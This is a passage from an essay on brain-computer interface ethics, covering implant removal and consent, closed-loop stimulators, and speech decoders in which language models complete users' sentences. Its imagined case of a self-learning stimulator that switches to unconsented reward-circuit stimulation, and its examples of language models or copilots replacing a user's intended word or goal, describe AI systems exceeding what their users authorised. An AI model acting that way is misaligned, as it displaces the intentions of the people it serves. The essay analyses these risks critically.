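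Cassinadri and Ienca conclude in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (2024) that sponsors and investigators owe patients like Leggett continued maintenance whichever view of the mind is right. They think the extended view matches her own description better and supports stricter duties. Her description doesn't prove that view, since people can also feel that a wedding ring is part of them. The practical difference between the views is also smaller than it appears. They differ most about someone who would not miss the device, such as Patient 4, who ignored it, but a device that its user ignores hardly meets the conditions for being part of a mind.

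### Agreeing to removal in advance

People who join a trial often sign a form stating that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. *Consent in flux*, published in June 2026, argues that attachment to an implant can weaken the authority of that agreement:

1. Before surgery, nobody can know what it will be like to live with the implant.
2. With use, the implant may become something the person depends on and acts through. One user of a brain-controlled robotic arm said that it "became my arm" on about the second day of training.
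3. Removal may then take away much more than the person could have understood when signing.
4. The agreement was valid when the person signed it, but it is not enough to justify removal years later. Doctors have to ask again.

Someone could object that people sometimes have good reason to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The paper replies that doctors do not normally hold a competent patient to an old directive after she has changed her mind. This reply is convincing whether or not the implant has become part of her, because a competent adult may refuse an operation for almost any reason.

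Attachment matters more for what other people owe her, because the right to refuse surgery does not oblige anyone to maintain the device. The paper draws on Sara Goering and colleagues' idea of "moral entanglement". A research team that trains a woman to rely on an implant, and watches her life improve, acquires responsibilities beyond the original protocol.

*Consent in flux* proposes that doctors ask for consent again at intervals, and that patients no longer automatically lose their implants when they leave a study. The default should be to let a patient keep a device she has become attached to, if that is safe and feasible. China's Hubei province has a standard price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface, but no matching arrangement for keeping one. Keeping an implant has dangers such as infection and shifting electrodes, and an old device may get in the way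 of a better one.

These reforms would have helped Leggett only if someone had also set money aside. Once the manufacturer was bankrupt, she would have faced the same two bad options even after a new conversation about consent.

Her wish to keep the device was at least good evidence of what she valued. The same wish can be less clear evidence in a patient with a stimulator, because a current that produces euphoria may also produce the desire to keep it on. If it does, the patient's attachment to the device proves as little as Chiang's gratitude to the people who brainwashed him.

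### Stimulation that adjusts itself

Leggett decided what to do about each warning, but a closed-loop stimulator adjusts its own current in response to brain signals, without its user or a doctor approving each change. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman who had been depressed since childhood and whom several antidepressants had failed to help. Her implant stimulated particular areas only when it detected activity linked to her symptoms, and she improved substantially and lastingly. The implant was meant to act before she felt worse, so asking her permission each time would have defeated its purpose.

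In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient, X, whose implant treats her depression with a self-learning algorithm. She has agreed to adaptive stimulation that works on her serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After some months, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and loses some self-control.

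Tesink and colleagues think this could infringe her rights over her own mind. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices some spots that aren't life-threatening, and performs a second procedure without asking. Someone can agree to a device that makes its own adjustments without agreeing to every adjustment it makes.

Rights usually protect people only against other moral agents. Lightning that triggers a seizure infringes nobody's rights. Tesink and colleagues therefore assume, with some philosophers, that a system can be a minimal moral agent if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, even if it has no consciousness and can't deserve blame. They acknowledge that many philosophers reject this. They then consider how the device might be related to X:

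- If X and the device are two agents, the device can infringe her rights as another person could.
- If the device has become part of her own agency, it can't infringe her rights, because rights hold against others. Her euphoria is then like a memory that comes to mind uninvited.
- If they form a hybrid that sometimes acts as one agent and sometimes as two, the answer depends on which they were doing at the time, and this may be very hard to tell.

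Counting a device as part of its user therefore strengthens Leggett's claim to keep her implant but weakens X's complaint about hers. X would have the least protection from her device when it was most deeply involved in her decisions, which is when she would need protection most. This is a good reason not to base her protection entirely on whether the device is a separate agent.

X's complaint may be better directed at people than at her implant. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or the doctor infringes her rights, since neither controls what a self-learning algorithm does months later. They also reject requiring the device to consult a doctor before unusual stimulation, because a seizure or an acute episode needs immediate treatment. But engineers could prevent the algorithm from stimulating the reward circuits at all, and a fixed limit causes no delay. If they could have set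 one and didn't, X can blame them without deciding whether her implant is a moral agent.

### What healthy users could expect

Even a successful treatment can be hard to live with. When Lea's compulsions receded, she found it unnerving to ask who she was after putting herself away for years. Other patients had to accept that it was too late for some of the things OCD had kept them from doing. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* uses the established term "burden of normality" for these psychological and social strains, which some patients feel when treatment restores what they had lost.

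In *Cognitive Enhancement with Brain Implants* (2018), Gilbert and Paul Tubig argue that people whose implants raise their mental capacities will probably experience abnormality at least as much as normality. They call this the burden of abnormality. Suppose Ben's implant raised his memory score from 71 to 140. He would become less like the people around him, whereas a patient who recovers becomes more like them. He would remember promises that his friends had forgotten making, and his colleagues might start leaving everything for him to remember.

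The prediction is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with patients. A few people with neurological disorders have gained some cognitive ability from their implants, and researchers know little about what that was like for them. Evidence from one group of patients does not easily apply even to another group. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that a change in personality may be an unwanted side effect for patients with a movement disorder but part of the recovery for patients with OCD.

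Of the reported effects, feeling more like oneself is the least likely to occur in healthy users. Lea felt that way because compulsions had dominated her life, and a healthy programmer has no compulsions for the current to remove. Impulsiveness, euphoria and unwanted desires are more likely to occur in healthy users, because they seem to depend on where the current goes and how strong it is. Patients' illnesses and drugs may also contribute, though.

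Tubig and Klein ask in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (2024) whether anyone can judge an enhanced mind before having one. In a poster on the same work (2024), they accept that enhancement may sometimes be transformative in this way, but maintain that interviews can still inform its ethics if researchers infer carefully from them. Healthy people can at least learn from interviews with patients that the user may be the last to notice a change.

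A healthy user could check for such changes more easily. Half of de Haan's patients tried to judge their new behaviour against how they had been before OCD, which for some meant going back to childhood. The programmer and her husband could compare her with how she was a month earlier. She could also switch the stimulator off for a week without an illness returning, which Adrian could not do. If she came to depend on it, she would be as vulnerable as Leggett to the manufacturer's bankruptcy, but she would go back to an ordinary memory rather than to unpredictable seizures.

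## Whose words are they when a language model completes what an implant reads?

A speech brain-computer interface (BCI) picks up an imperfect signal of what its user is trying to say, and a language model helps turn that signal into sentences. The device can therefore produce a sentence she didn't mean, even when she is entirely herself. It can't make her impulsive or euphoric, as a stimulator might, because it sends no current into her brain.

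Casey Harrell has used a speech BCI for longer than anyone else on record. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses people by damaging the connections between brain and muscle. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he and Card describe how he lost the ability to walk, then the use of a mouse and keyboard, and then his speech. Not being able to sing to his two-year-old daughter hurt him most. In 2023 he had four small arrays of electrodes implanted in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech, and he used them to write his share of the article.

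### From electrodes to a voice

Card (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, describes almost two years in which Harrell used the system at home. It works as follows:

1. Harrell tries to speak, although his muscles hardly respond. The 256 electrodes record the activity of nearby brain cells.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimates how likely it is that he was attempting each of the speech sounds of English.
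3. A simple language model, which knows how often words follow one another, combines these probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen while he is still speaking.
4. When he finishes, the software processes the whole recording again and lists the 100 most likely sentences.
5. A large language model scores these candidates again, and the best one replaces the draft. With the newest decoder, steps 4 and 5 typically take less than two seconds.
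6. Harrell can correct the sentence, send it to his computer or have a synthetic copy of his old voice read it aloud.

About a year after the operation, the researchers also began giving the large language model his recent sentences, so that it could favour candidates that fit the conversation.

By then the system was already fast and accurate enough for daily life. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Harrell produced almost two million words with it, at an average of 56 a minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. It was less accurate when he chose his own words. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were exactly right without correction and another 12.9% after he corrected them. He rated 26.1% "mostly correct", which by his own rule meant that at least two-thirds of the words were right. He considered the remaining 8%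 or so wrong.

These figures slightly understate the decoder's accuracy, because Harrell often strings several sentences together and a long utterance has more chances to contain an error. They also depend on his own ratings. Card had no independent way to check what Harrell meant to say, and neither do the people who talk to him.

### "Alone" or "home"

Suppose that Iris, who also has ALS, uses a similar system in hospital. Her sister has been asking the doctors when she can leave. Iris tries to say "I want to be alone." The signal from her brain is unclear, but fits "alone" slightly better than "home", by 0.6 to 0.4. The language model takes the earlier conversation into account and gives "alone" a probability of 0.01 as the next word and "home" 0.09. To combine the two kinds of evidence, the software multiplies them and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

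| Word | Brain signal | Language model | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 14% |
| home | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 86% |

Real systems score whole sentences and adjust the weight of each kind of evidence, but they combine the evidence in much the same way. Iris's synthetic voice says that she wants to be home, and her sister starts packing.

Iris was trying to say "alone", so when the language model produced "home", it gave her a word she didn't mean. If she had been trying to say "home", the same calculation would have corrected a noisy signal. The two cases differ in what Iris was trying to say, so we can't tell them apart by inspecting the software.

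The language model is still worth keeping. If its probabilities are accurate, "home" is the right word in 86 of every 100 such situations, and a decoder that relied on the brain signal alone would misreport Iris far more often. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues defend language models on these grounds in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, arguing that without them, current decoders are too inaccurate for users to write and send the messages they intend.

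But the remaining errors are more likely when Iris says something surprising. The language model helps when she says what people expect, but her brain signal has to outweigh it when she doesn't. For "alone" to win, the signal would have to favour it by more than nine to one. Harrell described something similar in answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He said that the decoder works much better with more context, and he blamed most of his completely wrong sentences on his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If he is right, the system is least reliable for his most distinctive remarks.

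Designers can reduce the language model's influence. If they halved its weight by taking the square root of its probabilities, "home" would still rank first, but at 67% instead of 86%. Harrell can also clear the recent sentences from the system's memory or stop it from using them, which would help Iris when she wants to change the subject. Either measure would make more of her ordinary sentences come out wrong.

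A language model also makes errors harder for listeners to notice. One of the sentences that Harrell rated only mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is good English, so a visitor might believe it was exactly what Harrell meant to say.

Human listeners guess from context too. Before he had the implant, Harrell relied on an assistant to interpret his speech, and he says that in an almost silent room only a tiny part of what he wanted to express got through. If Iris's sister had misheard "alone" as "home" over the noise of the ward, nobody would say the sister had taken over Iris's speech. However, a mishearing normally leaves the speaker's words unchanged, and others in the room may have heard them correctly, whereas the decoder's mistake comes out in Iris's own voice and everyone hears the same wrong word.

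Harrell's implant is a therapy, since it restores an ability he lost to disease. That affects what we should compare the device with, though it doesn't settle whether a given sentence is his. He can now read to his daughter, help with problems at school and take part in a noisy family conversation. A sentence with one wrong word may express him much better than the silence or the assistant's interpretation that it replaces.

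### A bouquet of carrots

Harrell's language model chooses among sentences that resemble the sounds he was attempting. Bradford Smith, who also has ALS and can't speak, has used a chatbot that writes the sentences for him. Smith was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, which he uses to move a cursor. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith announced on X that he was typing with his brain and invited people to ask him anything. He then had Grok, xAI's chatbot, turn text he supplied into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review in 2025.

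Smith's statement is a good answer to the question of who is responsible for the replies, but a less complete one for readers who wanted to know what a man can say with an implant. One reply to a user included the words "typing this straight from my brain", and Grok had helped to write it. By Kadlac's rule about what others can reasonably expect to know, those readers had a good claim to be told about Grok, because the conversation was about how Smith wrote.

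In another, more endearing example from Smith, a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith chose a bouquet of carrots from the options the AI offered. He called it a creative and funny idea, which is how people talk about somebody else's joke. He deserves credit for seeing that it was the best option and that his friend would like it, but not for thinking of it.

So far, Smith is in much the same position as Leila with her letter of apology, and his implant works mainly as a computer mouse. But his dependence on the system matters, because Leila's customer can walk into the shop and hear her apologize in her own words, while Smith's friends may have little else to compare his messages with. Even the voice that reads them out is a clone made from old recordings. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, the ethicist Nita Farahany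 argues that a chatbot involved in everything a person communicates is likely to have an outsized influence on what they say, and that what people express becomes part of who they are. Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controls Neuralink, xAI and X, could influence Smith's answers. Tangermann gives no evidence that Musk has done so, but a user in Smith's position would find it hard to prove that the words were free of such influence.

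Future devices could leave even more to the language model. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe a system that would decode only the topic and a basic intention, such as agreement or refusal. A language model trained on the user's writing would then produce the full statement. They warn of "agency erosion in translation", in which the decoder would lose most of the nuance in what the person felt and the language model would add its own. Designers would have to choose between a halting message that is faithful to the user and a polished one that may not be.

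How much information comes from the user therefore matters more than whether the system contains a language model. Harrell's brain activity provides evidence about nearly every sound in a sentence. If a device detected only that Iris agreed and then generated 30 words explaining why, most of the explanation would not be hers, even though the agreement was.

For *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and 51 online surveys with people who had neurodegenerative diseases that could take away their speech and movement. Participants considered six imagined situations in which a BCI used a language model built from their own words and phrases. They thought personalization would affect their identity, and their reasons for wanting it depended on whether it would help or harm their relationships. They wanted to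 sound like themselves, especially to people they loved, but some worried that a model built from their private phrases might reveal too much.

This is useful evidence about what such people value, but not about how they would feel after two years with the device. Someone who imagines the choice without time pressure may want every phrase to be her own, but still accept a suggestion when her daughter is waiting for an answer.

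### The piano that seemed to play itself

Bradford Smith knew that Grok had drafted his replies. With other devices, users may find it harder to tell what they did themselves. People are normally helped by their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, but a BCI can disturb it.

Nancy Smith enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. Years later, she received implants in a trial, including one in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. Scientific American recounts that when she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, it played simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But she felt as if the keys were hitting themselves and the piano knew the tune. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, says the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously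 attempted it.

The music was Smith's in most of the ways that matter. She wanted to play that tune, and the notes came from her brain's preparation to play it. She didn't feel that she was playing, probably because each note sounded before she was aware of trying. So a missing sense of agency doesn't show that a machine has taken over. If the designers had delayed every note by half a second, she might have felt that she was playing, although her brain would have contributed just as much.

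People can probably also feel like the author of something the machine contributed. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes AI as a dial that lets users trade agency for speed. He wonders whether users who give up some control will feel that their actions are disembodied or that they had wanted the result all along. The second possibility is more worrying for authorship because the user would have no reason to complain.

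A speech BCI can make this confusion more likely. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, point out that the systems don't show users where an error came from. When Iris sees "home" on the screen, she can't tell whether the language model replaced her intended word or a passing thought of her own bed affected the signal. She might reasonably conclude that part of her had wanted to go home.

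The same problem can arise with movement. Researchers have begun to give BCI users AI "copilots", according to the reference list of *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces. A copilot infers the user's goal and helps to reach it. Suppose Iris steers a robotic arm towards a table, and the copilot infers that she wants the cup and completes the grasp. If she did want the cup, the copilot has made up for an unsteady signal, but if she wanted the letter beside it, the copilot has replaced her goal with a more common one, as the language model did with "home". She can see the arm moving towards the cup and steer it away, though, whereas a word is spoken before she can change it.

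Harrell's system includes a modest form of this help. He selects on-screen buttons by looking at them, and the software pulls his gaze cursor towards the centre of the nearest one. This corrects his aim but leaves the choice of button to him, at least when the buttons are far enough apart.

Using AI, researchers at the company Synchron can detect, slightly before a user does, that she is about to select the wrong option. This signal could take such help further. Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, says that correcting these mistakes automatically would make the system faster but would also mean acting on the user's behalf. More cautiously, the device could pause and let the user choose again. A pause would take a moment and protect her from a slip, whereas an automatic correction would require the device to guess what she wanted.

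### Words that were never meant for anyone

A speech BCI can also produce words when its user doesn't intend to speak. When Harrell fell asleep with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech and produced nonsense. Card counts 3,714 such "sentences" from times when the eye tracker had not registered Harrell's gaze for at least two minutes, so he was probably tired or asleep. Nobody would attribute the nonsense to him, but a coherent sentence that he had thought and not meant to say would be harder to dismiss.

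In a 2025 study of four people with ALS or stroke, Stanford University researchers tested whether this could happen. According to NINDS, the US institute for neurological disorders, which helped fund the work, a BCI decoded sentences in real time as participants imagined saying them, without trying to move. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. Participants still preferred imagining speech to attempting it, mainly because it was less tiring.

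The researchers also gave participants tasks that didn't require speech, such as counting or remembering a sequence. The BCI picked up some of the numbers and sequences they were silently repeating. So reading only from motor areas does not fully protect private thoughts, at least those that people put into words.

The study also tested two safeguards. The first trained the decoder to distinguish attempted speech from inner speech and ignore inner speech. This works because attempted speech generally produces stronger signals, but it doesn't help people who want to communicate by inner speech. For them, the researchers added a password. According to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, participants started and stopped the decoding by thinking "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase that people rarely think by accident. The system recognized the password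 more than 98% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the system would unlock when nobody had thought the phrase, which matters more for privacy because a missed password only makes the user try again.

Sankaran and colleagues propose something similar for attempted speech, with a separate signal, such as an attempted hand movement, to mark where intended speech begins and ends. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues use the term "executory" control for control over whether the user speaks and which message she releases. They distinguish it from "guidance" control, which lets the user shape how the message comes out as she speaks. A password gives Iris executory control. It would keep the system quiet while she silently counts the ceiling tiles, but it would not stop "alone" from becoming "home".

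### Four tests of authorship

To decide whether a decoded sentence belongs to its user, we could ask whether she intended it beforehand, whether she could have stopped it, whether she accepts it afterwards or whether it sounds like her. Engineers who adopted one of these tests would build a different device from those who adopted another:

| Test | Design it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
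| Prior intention | More weight on the brain signal, with clear signals to start and stop | People often don't know exactly what they will say until they say it |
| Power to veto | A preview that the user approves before the voice speaks | A tired or hurried user may let a wrong sentence through |
| Later endorsement | Ratings and corrections after each sentence | She may accept a sentence because it is already there |
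| Fit with her style | A language model trained on her messages, and a copy of her voice | A good imitation can say things she never meant |

Iris had a definite intention, so the first test correctly shows that "home" was not her word. The sentence still passes the style test, since she has probably said a hundred times that she wants to be home. Style can help a decoder guess what she meant, and it matters to people who want to sound like themselves, but a sentence doesn't become hers just because it resembles others she has said. Likewise, a filter that removes swear words can make a user's speech less like her own without misstating her meaning. Harrell's system has such a filter, which he can turn off.

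Prior intention is less helpful in ordinary conversation, where people often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, following earlier writers, call these "hazy intentions". If Iris starts to describe her night on the ward and the system offers "restless", she may not have had a word in mind for it to match. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report a proposal that the most important question in such cases is whether she sufficiently endorses the output, and that owning the output means endorsing it in this way.

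But they also see how endorsement could go wrong. A user might read a sentence and think, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" The language model would then have helped form the opinion as well as express it, as writing suggestions did in the experiment where GPT-3 shifted people's views. Endorsement is better evidence when the user has other options and enough time to reject them all.

Endorsing a wrong sentence can also affect later ones. The researchers train Harrell's decoder on the sentences he marks as correct, and they warned him that careless ratings could make it less accurate. If Iris marks "home" as correct because it is close enough, the system will learn to associate her attempts to say "alone" with the word "home". The next time she tries to say "alone", the brain signal itself may seem to match "home" better.

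A right of veto protects Iris only if she can use it in time. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that a confirmation step can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a person's turn in a conversation. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, report that the sentences Harrell successfully corrected word by word averaged 18 words, and that he spent 46 seconds correcting each. At his usual speed, he could have said the whole sentence more than twice in that time.

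He still seems to think making corrections is worthwhile. As the researchers added better tools for replacing, inserting and deleting words, the average time he spent on corrections rose from 19 to 62 seconds, and the share of edited sentences that ended up fully correct rose from 40% to 59%. In conversation he often lets small errors go, but he can insist on the exact wording in a report or a message. When he needs to speak quickly in an emergency, he sometimes turns off the rating screen.

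Ideally, Iris could steer a sentence while it was forming, as people do when they hear themselves speak. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues think this would require much faster decoding, which might require the software to predict more of what she was going to say. Giving her this control could therefore also increase the language model's influence on what she says.

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that users should be able to switch between fast speech for everyday needs and slower, more controlled speech for serious decisions. If Iris asks for the window to be opened, a wrong word does little harm, and she can repeat herself. If a doctor asks whether she wants a ventilator to keep her alive, she should be able to read the answer before the voice speaks it, and the system should ignore what her family has just said. The doctor could also ask again in a way that makes the opposite answer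 more predictable. If Iris gives the same answer both times, it is unlikely to have come from the language model. The doctor should then accept it, because continuing to question a clear, repeated answer would also take the decision away from her.
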